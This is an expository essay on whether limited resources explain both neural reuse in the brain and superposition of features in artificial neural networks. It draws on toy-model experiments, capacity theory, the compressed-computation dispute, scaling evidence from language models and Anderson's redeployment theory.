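# Resource limits as an explanation of neural reuse in brains and superposition in artificial networks

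## What it means for a brain area or a network unit to be shared

In both brains and artificial neural networks, one part often serves several purposes. An area of the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, may be active both when people speak and when they plan a movement. An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple elements, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer before and passes on a number. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task. In a network that classifies photographs, one element may respond to both cats and cars. The word *unit* refers to either a neuron in a brain or an element in a network.

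Researchers have explained both neural reuse and superposition as responses to limited resources. A brain needs energy, space and wiring for its neurons, so using old circuits for new purposes would save resources. A network has a fixed number of units in each layer and may need to represent far more features than that, so training makes features share units. The similarity suggests a common cause, but whether there is one depends partly on what "shared" means. The word applies at three scales: the brain area, the single unit and the pattern of activity across a whole layer.

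### Areas that serve several tasks

*Neural reuse* is the use of one brain area or circuit for several functions or tasks. A much-discussed example is Broca's area, a patch of the left frontal lobe best known for its part in language. As Anderson pointed out in *Neural reuse* (2010), it is also active in imaging studies when people prepare movements, recognise other people's actions or imitate them.

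Without a restriction, the definition would count almost any variation in a task as reuse. In *Neural Reuse and the Nature of Evolutionary Constraints*, Rathkopf requires the tasks to be conceptually distinct, so that one does not entail the other. A travel mug that holds coffee on Monday and hot coffee on Tuesday has had one use, but holding soup would be a second. By the same test, an area that prepares movements in general and reaching movements in particular is not reused.

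Anderson also distinguishes an area's "working", the operation it carries out locally, from its "uses", the tasks that draw on that operation. In *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013) discuss a small circuit in the left precentral gyrus, a strip of cortex near the top of the head, that is involved in both awareness of one's fingers and the representation of number. They searched a database of 2,603 imaging studies and found 80 tasks that activated it: 60 in cognition, 11 in action, 7 in perception and 2 in emotion. They then looked for a single operation that all 80 tasks could use. If there is one, the circuit does the same thing in every task, which is a milder kind of sharing than two unrelated jobs competing for the same neurons.

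Claims about reuse mostly concern evolution and development. Reading is a good example of reuse in development, because writing is only about 6,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have shaped a circuit for it. Learning to read must therefore take over cortex that already did something else. *From Action to Cognition*, a review of theories of reuse, describes evidence that illiterate people respond to faces about equally in both hemispheres, while literate people respond more strongly in the right, because reading has taken over some of the face-sensitive cortex on the left. In this case the new use displaces some of the older function, whereas Anderson's definition of reuse emphasizes circuits that gain uses, often without losing their original ones.

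How shared an area looks also depends on how finely the cortex is divided. Anderson and Penner-Wilger report that 78 large regions were active on average in 95 tasks across 9 of the 11 kinds examined. When the brain was divided into 1,054 pieces, those with enough data averaged a little over 10 experiments across 5 kinds. Some of that drop is an artefact, since a piece with few experiments has less chance to show its range, but some of it may be real. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko and colleagues examined Broca's area one person at a time. They found spots that responded more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words, and others that responded more to the nonsense lists, which indicates sensitivity to difficulty because those lists are harder to remember. Further tests, including arithmetic, working memory and cognitive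 control, supported the separation between language-selective and domain-general regions. Broca's area can thus be shared as a whole while parts of it specialise.

### Units that respond to several things

A single neuron that responds to combinations of task variables is usually said to have *mixed selectivity*. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) require the variables to be statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one variable. In linear mixed selectivity, the neuron's activity is a weighted sum of several variables, as when a neuron responds to praise in an email and also to spoken praise. In nonlinear mixed selectivity, the activity cannot be expressed as a weighted sum of the variables.

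In one task from their paper, a subject receives one of two context signals and then chooses between two cues, and the context determines which choice earns a reward. Let *s* stand for the cue and *c* for the context, each either 0 or 1. A neuron whose activity is 2*s* + *c* is linearly mixed. A neuron that fires only when *s* and *c* are both 1 is nonlinearly mixed, because a weighted sum that is zero for the cue alone and zero for the context alone must also be zero for the two together. Tye and colleagues regard pure selectivity as the exception in cortex, common mainly where signals enter the sensory systems and leave the motor ones. They attribute mixing to the flexibility it gives, which is a different explanation from saving neurons.

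The corresponding term for artificial networks is *polysemantic unit*, a unit that responds to several unrelated features. A *feature* is a property of the input that a system represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, one unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

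What should count as a feature is less clear than these examples suggest. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit of its own, though they admit that this is slightly circular. Counting any function of the input seemed too broad to them, since a blend of cat and car would qualify. Counting only properties that humans understand seemed too narrow, because a network might find something useful about proteins that no chemist has noticed. Their definition also leaves the word "unrelated" open to dispute, since a unit that looks polysemantic against one list of features may turn out, against a better list, to follow a single feature that nobody had thought of.

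### Directions across a layer

A layer with *m* units produces *m* numbers at a time, and those numbers mark a point in a space of *m* dimensions. A feature can correspond to a direction in that space, that is, to a fixed pattern across the units. The layer's activity is then the sum of the patterns for whatever features are present, each scaled by the feature's strength:

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ

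Here *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and *w*ᵢ is its direction. The simplest way to read a feature back is to take the inner product of the layer's activity and *w*ᵢ, which means multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the results. When two directions are perpendicular (orthogonal), their inner product is zero and neither feature affects the reading of the other. A space of *m* dimensions can have at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions.

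Suppose a network has two units and represents two features, French by the direction *w*₁ = (1, 0) and dogs by *w*₂ = (0, 1). Each feature has its own unit, so each unit has one meaning. Turning both directions by 45 degrees gives *w*₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and *w*₂ = (−0.71, 0.71).

| Text | Activity with one feature per unit | Activity after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| In French, no dog | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
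| Mentions a dog, not in French | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| In French and mentions a dog | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

After the rotation, the left-hand unit rises for French and falls for dogs, and the right-hand unit rises for both. Someone examining each unit separately would call it polysemantic, and a neuroscientist would call it linearly mixed. The two directions are still perpendicular, since 0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, so both features can be read back exactly. For the text in the bottom row, the reading for French is 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, and the reading for dogs is also 1. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to show that changing the axes can make units polysemantic without changing the overlap between directions. There is no superposition before or after the rotation, because the two features have two dimensions to occupy.

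Packing begins with a third feature, because three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular. The most even arrangement sets them 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of −½. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings for the three features are 1, −½ and −½. The two unwanted values are *interference*, the error in reading one feature that comes from others stored in overlapping directions. The rectifier, or ReLU, a common operation in networks, removes this interference completely by replacing negative numbers with zero. But if all three features are present at equal strength, their patterns cancel and the layer's activity is (0, 0), the same as if none were present. The arrangement works as long as the features seldom occur together.

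*Superposition* is the storage of features along overlapping directions from which each feature can still be read back, which lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues require overlap, which the rotated pair lacks. They also require a single decoding procedure that recovers every feature to a stated accuracy, since overlapping directions that cannot be decoded store very little. Elhage and colleagues, who trained small networks that developed such arrangements, use the simpler criterion of more features than dimensions.

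Superposition in this plainer sense implies that some units are polysemantic. If every unit responded to at most one feature, a layer could represent no more features than it has units. Inferring superposition from polysemantic units is a mistake, as the rotation shows, and the essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that makes the same point. The mistake is easy to make because polysemantic units are simple to observe, while overlapping directions are not, since the features of a trained network are not known in advance. A review of research on the inner workings of networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), accordingly treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that has yet to be established.

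The aligned and rotated codes are equally good for a later layer that only takes weighted sums. The difference matters when an operation acts on each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*. A ReLU, for example, encourages features to line up with units. They mention a hypothesis from neuroscience that energy use has the same effect in brains, assuming that a neuron's energy use rises in proportion to its firing rate or more slowly. The table roughly shows why. Ignoring signs, a French text with no dog produces a total activity of 1 in the aligned code and 1.41 in the rotated one. When both features are present, the totals are 2 and 1.41, so the aligned code saves activity overall only if the features rarely occur together. In that case, a shortage of energy favours neurons with a single meaning.

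### Three meanings of "sparse"

Arguments about sharing lean heavily on the word "sparse", which has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

- *Feature sparsity*: each feature is present in only a small share of inputs. Few texts mention dogs.
- *Activity sparsity*: only a small share of units is active at any moment.
- *Connection sparsity*: only a small share of the possible connections between units exists.

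Features, activity and connections can each be sparse without the others. For example, if each feature is rare but its pattern involves all thousand units of a layer, the features are sparse and the activity is dense. If each unit in the next layer also receives input from only ten of those thousand, the connections are sparse too, but the activity is still dense.

The argument that energy limits lead to superposition by making the brain's codes sparse relies on two different meanings of "sparse." Energy limits affect how many neurons fire, which is activity sparsity. The three directions in the plane depended instead on feature sparsity, or how rarely features coincide, which is mostly a property of the environment or the network's training data. Elhage and colleagues set feature sparsity by hand when they generated the inputs for their toy networks.

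Authors use "sparsity" for related but different quantities. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses it to mean that far fewer features are active on one input than there are units, and that there are far fewer units than features. A network whose features are each rarely present can meet this condition. With 10,000 features, each present in one input out of 1,000, about ten are active at a time, so a layer of 1,000 units would meet it. This calculation does not determine how many of the 1,000 units are active.

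### The common-cause argument

With these terms fixed, the case for treating sharing in brains and in networks as one phenomenon comes down to three premises:

1. Brains reuse parts because energy, tissue and wiring are scarce.
2. Networks superpose features because dimensions are scarce.
3. Neural reuse and superposition are cases of one principle, which predicts when sharing occurs.

Some researchers explicitly argue that brains reuse areas because resources are limited. Anderson and Penner-Wilger attribute this view to embodied cognitive science, a school that treats thinking as an outgrowth of bodily action. On that view, "resource constraints and efficiency considerations" require a new ability to draw on existing resources wherever possible. Maps of areas that serve many tasks show that reuse occurs, but they do not by themselves show that resource limits cause it, since evolution might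 redeploy an old circuit simply because it was available.

The causal claim is easier to test in networks, at least in small models, where an experimenter can set the number of dimensions and look directly at the directions that training produces. It is unclear how far the result applies to large networks, whose features nobody knows in advance.

The claim that a single principle covers both brains and artificial networks has the least support so far, though recent theoretical work leans towards it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* suggests that the property that allows such packing may help explain the success of both biological and artificial networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) goes further and assumes that both operate in superposition, partly because of mixed selectivity. The rotated code is a reason for caution, because its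 two units have mixed selectivity without superposition. The 2026 paper also leaves open whether brain activity fits this description. It cites face-tuned cells, whose preferences are strikingly similar across individuals and species, as a sign that some prominent features have their own neurons.

Even if the other two premises were true, the third would not follow, because brains and artificial networks seem to face different kinds of limit. The width of a network's layer is a ceiling that a designer sets before training starts, while a brain continually uses resources on its neurons, their activity and their connections. Either limit could lead to sharing, but reducing the resources needed for upkeep would relax only the brain's. Sharing can also occur at different scales. If language and arithmetic engage separate sets of neurons within one cortical area, the area is reused, but there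 is no superposition because the two sets of neurons correspond to perpendicular directions. A principle that covers both systems would have to specify what is scarce in each, and at which of the three scales the shortage should lead to sharing.

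## Why networks with too few dimensions store features in overlapping directions

The second premise of the common-cause argument is that superposition results from a shortage of dimensions. Experiments on small networks largely support this, but they also show that a shortage by itself often makes a network drop features. Storing features in overlapping directions helps when the features seldom occur together and the network can filter out the small errors that overlap causes. Superposition also seems to arise less readily when a layer has to compute something new than when it only has to store what it receives.

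### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown features by defining the features themselves. Each input to their toy model is a list of *n* numbers, one strength for each feature. A feature is present with probability *p*, in which case its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise its strength is zero. Each feature also has an importance, *I*ᵢ, which sets how heavily errors in that feature count.

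The network first compresses the *n* strengths into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*. These numbers are the layer's activity *h*, the same weighted sum of feature directions as before. It then tries to recover each strength from *h*, which gives a reading *r*ᵢ for each feature:

*r*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

The dot stands for the inner product, and *b*ᵢ is a constant, the bias, which training can adjust. This decoder is "tied", meaning that it reads each feature along the same direction that stores it. Training adjusts the directions and the biases to minimise the loss, which is the average over many inputs of

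*I*₁(*f*₁ − *r*₁)² + *I*₂(*f*₂ − *r*₂)² + … + *I*ₙ(*f*ₙ − *r*ₙ)²

This formula has no term for sharing. Training may shrink a feature's direction to zero, which means the network has dropped the feature. It may also leave the direction perpendicular to all the others, so that the feature has its own dimension, or overlapping with some of them.

As a control, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU, and it kept the *m* most important features and dropped the rest, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on rarity. In one experiment they compressed five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the two most important each got a dimension and the network dropped the other three. When each feature was present in one input out of five, the four most important formed two pairs, with the features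 in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the network dropped only the fifth. At one input in ten, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger versions, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 in 20, behaved in much the same way, and the less important features began to share dimensions first.

Overlap causes less error when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. If five features are each present half the time, independently, about 81% of inputs contain two or more of them. If each is present 5% of the time, only about 2% do, while 20% contain exactly one. Nearly all the loss then comes from inputs with a single feature, and on those inputs a ReLU can remove most of the interference. With two opposite directions, or three at 120 degrees, all of that interference is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. In a pentagon, a feature at strength 1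 produces readings of −0.81 for the two features farthest away and +0.31 for its two neighbours, and the positive readings remain. A small negative bias can remove those too, but it also weakens the true reading, and the trained networks made up for this by lengthening the directions. The version without a ReLU can't remove interference this way, so every overlap adds error whenever a feature is present.

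### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case needs no training at all. Shi and colleagues work through an example with one unit and two features, each present with probability *p*, independently, and always at strength 1. The network can store the first feature exactly and always read the second as absent. Or it can share the unit by storing

*h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂

and reading the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). The table gives the squared error, added over both features, when *p* = 0.05.

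| Features present | Probability | *h* when sharing | Error when sharing | Error when dropping the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Sharing fails only in the bottom row, where the two features cancel and the network reads both as absent. Its average error is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005. Dropping the second feature fails whenever that feature is present, so its average error is 0.05, ten times as much. For any *p*, the average error is 2*p*² with sharing and *p* with dropping, so sharing gives less error when *p* is below ½. This comparison counts only errors, and penalties for having a unit or for activating it can change the result.

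The threshold of ½ assumes that the network reads a dropped feature as zero. With the bias in the toy model, the network can fill in the feature's average instead, which lowers the error from dropping it to *p*(1 − *p*) and the threshold to ⅓. If the network can also output the best estimate of each shared feature when *h* is 0, the threshold returns to ½. The ReLU assumption matters more, because the best linear reading of *h* accounts for only half the variance of each feature at any *p*. That leaves a total error of *p*(1 − *p*), the same as dropping one feature and filling in its average. So in this example the whole advantage of sharing comes from the nonlinear decoder.

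How often two features occur together matters as much as how rare they are. Let *q* be the probability that both are present. Sharing a unit then gives an expected error of 2*q*, while dropping one feature still gives *p*, so sharing is better if fewer than half of one feature's appearances coincide with the other's. Even fairly common features can share a unit without error if they never occur together, but very rare features should not share in this way if they always do. Elhage and colleagues found the same tendency when they trained networks on correlated features. The networks tended to represent features that rarely occurred together in opposite directions, and features that often did in perpendicular directions when there was room. When there wasn't, the network sometimes merged the features into a single direction for their combination.

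When sharing a dimension would cause more error than dropping a feature, the less important feature is the one to drop. Suppose that errors in the first feature have weight 1 and errors in the second have weight *I*, with *I* less than 1. Dropping the second feature now gives a weighted error of *pI* and sharing gives *p*²(1 + *I*), so sharing is better when *p* is below *I*/(1 + *I*). If the second feature is one tenth as important as the first, *p* must be below about 0.09.

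Elhage and colleagues mapped this boundary by training ten networks at each combination of *p*, from 1 down to 0.01, and importance of the second feature, from 0.1 to 10. In the three regions of the map, the second feature was missing, shared the dimension with the first, or occupied it alone, and the borders between regions were sharp. Their features vary in strength, so the borders lie in different places from those in the worked example, but they are sharp for the same reason. Each arrangement has its own curve of loss against *p* and *I*. Where two curves cross, the lowest loss changes continuously, but the weights that achieve it jump from one arrangement to another. Elhage and colleagues call this jump a phase change.

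### How features divide up the dimensions

With many features, it helps to have a measure of how much room each one gets. The *feature capacity* of feature *i* is

*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ)² / [(*w*ᵢ · *w*₁)² + (*w*ᵢ · *w*₂)² + … + (*w*ᵢ · *w*ₙ)²]

The denominator includes the feature's overlap with itself, so *C*ᵢ is 1 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and falls towards 0 as overlaps accumulate. A feature with no direction has a capacity of 0. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of ½, each of three features at 120 degrees has ⅔, and each of five features pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon has ⅖. The capacities in each arrangement add up to the number of dimensions it fills, which is 1 for the pair and 2 for the other two. In general, the capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than *m*.

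Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features and measured each feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension it gets. The values clustered at a few fractions, including ¾, ⅔, ½ and ⅖, which correspond to features arranged in tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. The value ½ persisted over a wide range of feature rarity. The researchers suspect that this neat geometry is at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

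*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats capacity as a limited resource that a network divides among features. At the best allocation, a little extra capacity would lower the loss equally for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension, because otherwise moving capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss further. Some features are so important that even the last increment of a full dimension lowers the loss by more than this shared amount, so they get a dimension each. Others are so unimportant that even the first increment lowers it by less, so the network drops them. Features get a fraction of a dimension only if capacity has diminishing returns. If each increment lowered the loss by more than the one before, the network would do best to concentrate capacity on a few features and give the others none.

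To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues used a model that they could solve exactly. The network has to output a weighted sum of squares, *v*₁*f*₁² + … + *v*ₙ*f*ₙ², where *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, and its *m* units can only square their inputs. The features are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of one. With the best bias, the expected loss is

(*k* − 1) × Σᵢ (|*w*ᵢ|² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 × Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

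The first sum measures how far each feature's weight is from its proper value, and the second measures interference. The number *k* is the features' *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average second power. Kurtosis is high when a quantity is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is present with probability *p*, and uniformly distributed around zero when present, has a kurtosis of 9/(5*p*), which exceeds 3 when *p* is below 0.6.

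The formula also shows why 3 is the critical value. At *k* = 3 both sums have the same weight, and the loss is lowest when the network keeps the *m* most important features and drops the rest, much as in the toy model without a ReLU. Below 3, interference has more weight, and sharing dimensions is never optimal. Above 3, leaving a feature out adds more to the loss than some interference does, and features of moderate importance share dimensions.

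Take three features and two dimensions, where two of the features have importance 1. The solution of Scherlis and colleagues gives these limits for the third:

| Chance that each feature is present | Kurtosis | Third feature dropped if its importance is below | Third feature gets its own dimension if its importance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.12 | 1.79 |
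| 0.05 | 36 | 0.06 | 1.89 |

When the features are always present, the third feature never shares a dimension with another, whatever its importance. When each feature is present in one input out of twenty, the third shares a dimension unless it is nearly twice as important as the others or has less than about 6% of their importance.

Scherlis and colleagues trained their own model and that of Elhage and colleagues with three different nonlinear operations, and the broad pattern held. When features were common, they switched abruptly between being dropped and getting a full dimension, and when features were rare, there was a region where they shared dimensions. But important features do not always get their own dimension. With six features in three dimensions, the model of Elhage and colleagues let a feature share even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. The kurtosis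 threshold of 3 does not carry over either. The present-or-absent features in the two-feature example have a kurtosis above 3 only when *p* is below about 0.21 or above 0.79, yet sharing beat dropping at any *p* below ½.

Removing the shortage of dimensions directly tests whether it causes the overlap. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on synthetic data and found that the feature directions became perpendicular once the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. This supports the second premise for overlapping directions in small networks, although polysemantic units can also arise in networks with spare dimensions.

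### Storing features and computing with them

Superposition can store many features in few dimensions. An *m*-dimensional space has at most *m* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of directions that are perpendicular to within a fixed tolerance can grow exponentially with *m*. If only a few features are ever present together, the network width needed to store them therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of possible features.

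Whether a layer has too few dimensions also depends on the decoder. According to Shi and colleagues, for a single linear map to recover every combination of up to *k* features (here a count, not the kurtosis), the layer's width must grow almost as fast as *k*². If the decoder instead searches for the sparsest explanation of the layer's activity, the width needs to grow only roughly in proportion to *k*, provided the directions are suitable. In principle, a single number of unlimited precision could encode any number of features. At limited precision, rearranging the directions does not increase the number of different states a layer can take, so superposition reduces the number of units needed without increasing how much information the layer can hold.

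Computing new features is harder than storing them. A later layer might need a unit or a direction for "written in French and mentions a dog", which combines two stored features. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, whose result Shi and colleagues review, Adler and Shavit (2024) considered networks that must compute any chosen list of *N* such pairings. The stored outputs only have to identify the few that are true of the current input, but the weights must record which two inputs belong to each of the *N* outputs, which takes on the order of *N* log *N* bits. A layer of *m* units that feeds another of the same size has *m*² weights, so if the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, *m* must grow at least as fast as the square root of *N* log *N*.

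For a million outputs, log₂ *N* is about 20. Ignoring constant factors, which the theory does not settle, a network needs a width of about 20 to store the outputs and about 4,500 to compute them. Even with 4,500 units, many outputs must share each unit, and Adler and Shavit construct networks that come close to this limit when at most two input features are present. Computation in superposition is therefore possible, but its capacity grows roughly with the square of the width, while storage capacity can grow exponentially.

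This limit applies to a network design that must be able to produce any list on demand. A single fixed task can need less. Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes the "and" of every pair of inputs at once. Each unit receives a random subset of the inputs and switches on when at least two are present. One reads a given pair by averaging the units connected to both inputs. The width at which the design is guaranteed to work grows only with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. But for a million inputs this is about 25 billion, so we can infer little from the result about networks of practical size.

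Designs of this kind show which weights would work, but there is less evidence that training finds them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature. A separate circuit for each feature would need two units, one for positive values and one for negative. When features were rare and there were too few units for separate circuits, the trained network shared units among features and still produced useful outputs.

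### The dispute over compressed computation

A more ambitious example has been disputed. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply the ReLU to each of 100 rare inputs. A simple strategy is to give 50 inputs a unit each and ignore the other 50. When an input is present, its value is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so ignoring it gives an average squared error of 1/6. Ignoring half of the inputs therefore gives an average error of 1/12, or 0.0833, per input. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 functions with 50 units.

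Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to something else. The network adds its input directly to its output, by way of a layer in which each input has a random direction. These directions overlap slightly, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. The hidden units therefore had two jobs, to compute the ReLUs and to cancel the leak. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the set-up is equivalent to training a plain network on the target

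ReLU(*f*) + *Mf*

where the matrix *M* describes the leak. When they set *M* to zero, the network no longer beat the simple strategy on rare inputs. The advantage grew with the size of the leak up to a point and then shrank. A network trained with the leak fell back to the simple strategy's error as soon as they continued its training without it, so the leak was not merely helping training to find a better solution.

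This is good evidence that the original result did not show what it seemed to show, but the explanation is incomplete. Bhagat and colleagues built a solution by hand from *M* alone, which beat the simple strategy but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues also point out that the reported curves come from single runs without error bars.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the leak and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) The fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones. One error of 1 and two errors of 0.7 give almost the same squared loss, 1 against 0.98, but with fourth powers the two smaller errors give a loss of only 0.48. Ignoring an input altogether produces large errors, so a fourth-power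 loss penalises it heavily.

The resulting network served all 100 inputs. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, each input used 5 to 7 of the 50 units, and each unit served 10 to 12 inputs. The simple strategy had 28 times the trained network's loss. When the experimenters moved one input's pattern of activity onto another input's units, the strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tried. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also replaced the learned pattern of connections with hand-designed patterns, and the loss rose by only 10 to 20%. The computation was approximate because the outputs were too weak, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of the target of 1.

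When trained with ordinary squared error, the same network handled half of its inputs and ignored the rest. Both versions had 50 units for 100 functions and differed only in how training penalised errors, so the shortage of units alone did not determine whether they were shared. In the storage model of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, squared error was enough to produce sharing. One pair of tasks cannot establish a general difference between storage and computation.

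### Evidence from large language models

Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what would generalise from their toy models to real networks. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) make the most quantitative attempt to connect the two in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They ask whether superposition can explain why larger language models make smaller errors, and why the errors shrink so regularly.

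The average squared overlap between pairs of *n* unit vectors in *m* dimensions is at least (*n* − *m*)/(*m*(*n* − 1)). When *n* is much larger than *m*, this minimum is close to 1/*m*. If a network represents all its features and most of its loss comes from interference, which grows with the squared overlap, then the loss should fall in proportion to 1/*m*, so doubling the width *m* should halve it.

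Liu and colleagues first checked this in a version of the toy model with up to 10,240 features, some more frequent than others. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero. With strong weight decay, the network kept roughly as many features as it had dimensions, and its loss depended on how often the dropped features occurred. With the opposite setting, which pushes every direction towards length 1, the network represented nearly all of the features, and the loss fell roughly as 1/*m* for a wide range of frequency patterns. The prediction failed when a few features were far more common than the rest. The experiment also bears on the second premise, because changing this one setting, with the same features, frequencies and width, moved the network between dropping features and sharing dimensions.

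They then turned to four families of openly available language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They examined the output head, the last set of weights in a language model. It contains one direction for each token, a word or piece of a word, and scores each token by the inner product of its direction with the final layer's activity. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. The vocabularies contain more than fifty thousand tokens and the layers have at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/*m*. For the loss, they fitted the formula

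loss = *C*/*m*^α + a constant

where the constant stands for the part of the loss that width cannot remove, such as real uncertainty about the next word. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04. At that value, doubling the width divides the removable part of the loss by about 1.9 instead of 2. From published results on another family, Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

These numbers are close to the prediction, but they are weaker evidence for superposition inside language models than they may seem. A head with far more tokens than dimensions must have overlapping directions unless it leaves most tokens without one, so overlap there is expected. As Shi and colleagues note, the measurements do not cover the layers in between, where features such as "written in French" would be. An exponent near 1 could also have another cause. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier model that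 also predicts a loss inversely proportional to width, because many parts of the network do the same job and their errors average out, though they think this model applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. Wider language models are also usually deeper, and to explain the exponent for the whole loss, Liu and colleagues have to assume that the errors due to limited depth shrink at about the same rate.

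They also leave open why language models would be in strong superposition, since ordinary training does not include the setting that produced it in their toy model. One possibility they raise is that a language model's layers are wide enough for all the token directions to be nearly perpendicular, so sharing dimensions would cause little interference. Another is that the loss used to train language models may give even unimportant tokens their own direction. The question is even less settled outside the output head, because polysemantic units can have causes other than a shortage of dimensions, and according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

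## Energy and tissue costs as reasons to reuse cortex

The evidence for premise 1, that brains reuse parts because resources are scarce, is less direct than the evidence from small artificial networks, because researchers cannot rerun the evolution of the cortex with a smaller energy supply. There is a good case that energy limits affect how often neurons fire and how precisely they respond, but it is much less clear that these limits lead neurons or areas to take on more functions. The theorist most closely associated with neural reuse does not rely on that claim.

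### Anderson's reasons for reuse

Anderson's theory of massive redeployment starts from the idea that "evolutionary considerations might often favor reusing existing components for new tasks" over building new circuits. In an earlier paper, *Evolution of cognitive function via redeployment of brain areas*, Anderson compares this to software engineering, where programmers reuse a component from one program in another without disrupting the first. A new ability needs either a new circuit or an old one that already does something useful for it. The more circuits a brain has, the more likely it is that one of them will be useful for the new ability.

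The same reasoning answers the objection that new uses for old circuits would be hard to find. An engineer might well fail to find a new use for one particular circuit, but Anderson thinks of natural selection as a search through many components for a few that happen to help, whatever their original purpose. The argument doesn't depend on energy being scarce, because even a brain with unlimited energy might acquire a new ability more easily by connecting old circuits in a new way than by growing new ones.

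He does appeal to tissue at one point, when discussing the hypothesis that the layout of the cortex minimises the length of its wiring. He remarks that the total mass of neural tissue should also stay small, and that reuse would help. But this is only one of four reasons he gives for why reuse is compatible with economical wiring, and the theory does not depend on it.

Anderson also rejects an argument for reuse based on energy. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2006 that if saving energy mattered most, a brain should have as few systems as possible, but that evolution needs systems that can change separately. He therefore expected many systems that share parts. Anderson replies that energy limits predict "more compact or localized, not necessarily fewer brain systems". A compact system needs fewer long connections, so limited energy could lead to a patchwork of small specialised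 areas just as easily as to sharing. He adds that systems with shared parts can't change separately. If a radio and a tape player share a chip, changing the chip to improve the radio may make the tape player worse. If so, sharing makes later evolution harder, even if it saves energy.

Sharing might also cause interference between tasks. Anderson answers that animals in most environments do not face all their problems at once, so one circuit can serve several purposes at different times. Bad weather, for example, rarely arrives together with predators, rivals and a food shortage. Features in a network share dimensions under a similar condition, when they are rarely active together. When demands do coincide, as they can for someone operating complicated machinery, Anderson expects performance to suffer. His argument explains why reuse would do little harm, but not why it occurs.

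Unlike scarcity alone, the redeployment hypothesis also predicts that older areas should have more uses than newer ones, because they have been available for longer. There is little agreement on which areas are older, so Anderson used position as a stand-in, assuming that areas at the back of the cortex are generally older than those at the front. Across 135 imaging experiments, areas further back tended to be used in more tasks, with a correlation of −0.41 between forward position and the number of tasks. In a larger set of 1,469 experiments, the correlation between forward position and the number of different kinds of task was −0.31. Position therefore accounts for roughly 17% of the variation in the first case and 10% in the second.

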